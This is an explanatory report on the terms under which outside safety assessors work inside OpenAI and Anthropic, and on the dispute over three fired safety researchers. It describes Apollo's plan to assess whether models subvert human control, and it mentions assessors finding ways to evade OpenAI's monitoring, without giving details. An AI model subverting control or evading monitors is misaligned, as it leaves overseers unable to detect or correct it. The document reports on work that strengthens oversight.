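Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but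 it is poorly placed to tell the public whether a training run went well when it helped to fix that run.

METR takes no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays the other three assessors.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo has been the most open about its terms. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo's team of six will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, each setting out its methods, conclusions and any questions it couldn't assess.

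Apollo's access covers only agreed questions, models and periods. According to Infobae, OpenAI can withhold information even within those limits, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavorable.

Separate terms cover what Apollo may publish. Mowshowitz quotes them from Apollo's own summary:

- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
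- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
- Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Some press accounts give a harsher impression. Mother Jones listed OpenAI's grounds for withholding information but didn't mention that OpenAI can't withhold a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, says that assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. This is accurate, but readers could easily miss that Apollo may explain what is lost through the redactions. The word "request", however, may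 make OpenAI's role sound weaker than it is. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence Apollo makes public.

The attestation rule is unusual because the developer signs a statement for the assessor. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this and publish it if OpenAI did. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it found. If Apollo found no logs, it could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and how much that weakened Apollo's conclusions.

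This is a reasonable way to handle an unconfirmed remark, since the engineer might have misremembered the weekend or misunderstood why someone turned the monitor off. Readers also learn more from a disclosed refusal than from silence, but they may not be able to tell whether OpenAI refused because the claim was false, secret or embarrassing. When Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI may also be able to work out who talked. If only four people knew about the monitor, the engineer might reasonably decide to say nothing.

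OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest names for it. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee could hardly use this route to report a problem without her managers knowing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

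### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. Around the beginning of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with the researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

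The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them, all reported in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

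OpenAI maintains that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said they had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published the day before. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They didn't describe the breach, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

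Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its model designs, and disappearing messages look suspicious, although many people use them routinely. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation, and a company that had retaliated against its critics would have a strong reason to deny it.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Their other fear, that former colleagues would be afraid to speak, is harder to check. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang describes the message to remaining staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Even if OpenAI was right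 to dismiss all three, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe. A list of approved employees might help a little, because people on it would know they are allowed to talk.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

The November terms fall well short of what most people would call employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages matter because they show what people wrote when a problem arose, before anyone knew an assessor would ask about it. Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

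OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, called the access "deep" and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

Access to the evidence for a specific claim can be more useful to assessors than being embedded at the developer, since a team of six couldn't read everything in four months anyway. But when a developer and its assessor agree on the questions in advance, the assessor is less likely to find a problem nobody had thought to ask about. A month earlier, Anthropic gave METR access close to that of its own risk teams, so it is hard for OpenAI to argue that outsiders can't safely have more.

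Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, and he considers the assessors credible, but he thinks the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge, and he hopes the pilot is a step toward fulfilling the pledge.

The table compares the terms of the three arrangements for which the most detail is public.

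| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Two, for three weeks | Six, announced in October | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, with a few exclusions | Agreed questions, models and periods, and approved staff |
| What they may publish | A broad summary | Their findings, without prior approval | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
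| What the developer may remove | Sensitive information | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable |
| May the assessors discuss redactions? | Not independently | Yes | Yes |

So far, the terms for Apollo are only promises. Apollo hasn't said when its four months begin, but even if they began on the day of the announcement, they wouldn't end until mid-March 2027. A week after the announcement, METR's list of publications contained nothing from its November agreement with OpenAI, but it was too soon to expect anything.

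### Which secrets needed protection

The developers and assessors in these trials withheld several kinds of information, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others. A working method for evading OpenAI's monitoring is sensitive until OpenAI has fixed the weakness. Once an independent party has checked the fix, assessors could probably describe the problem in general terms. Even before that, METR and Redwood could tell the public that they had found new vulnerabilities and that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the fixes.

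The techniques behind Anthropic's faster research may stay sensitive for longer, because another developer could use them at any time. Yet METR was able to publish its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Readers had to trust METR about the evidence, but they could compare the estimate with Anthropic's later releases and with the analysis that McCandlish promised to publish.

Model architecture is the most awkward case because it is both a closely guarded commercial secret and relevant to safety. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new designs could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before writing each piece of their visible reasoning, which may leave human overseers with less to read. An assessor could warn the public about that without publishing the design,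 but it would first need to see the design, or at least enough test results to measure the effect. Anthropic's agreement doesn't give METR routine access to architecture.

There is little reason to hide facts about the assessment itself, such as how long it lasted, what the developer refused to show, how many passages it removed and whether it declined to confirm something an employee said. These facts reveal almost nothing about how a model works or how to attack it. OpenAI restricted some of them in the summer pilot but let Apollo publish similar ones in its November agreement, so the company seems to have decided the earlier restriction was unnecessary.

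METR's findings about monitoring and the pace of research were uncomfortable for the companies, but both could tolerate them. Apollo's assessment could be a harder test of what an outside assessor can publish. If Apollo found that OpenAI's training had encouraged models to work against their developers, OpenAI would have a strong interest in hiding the evidence, much of which would come from training records it could reasonably call confidential. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain what OpenAI had removed, but readers would have to decide whether to believe the conclusion without seeing that evidence.
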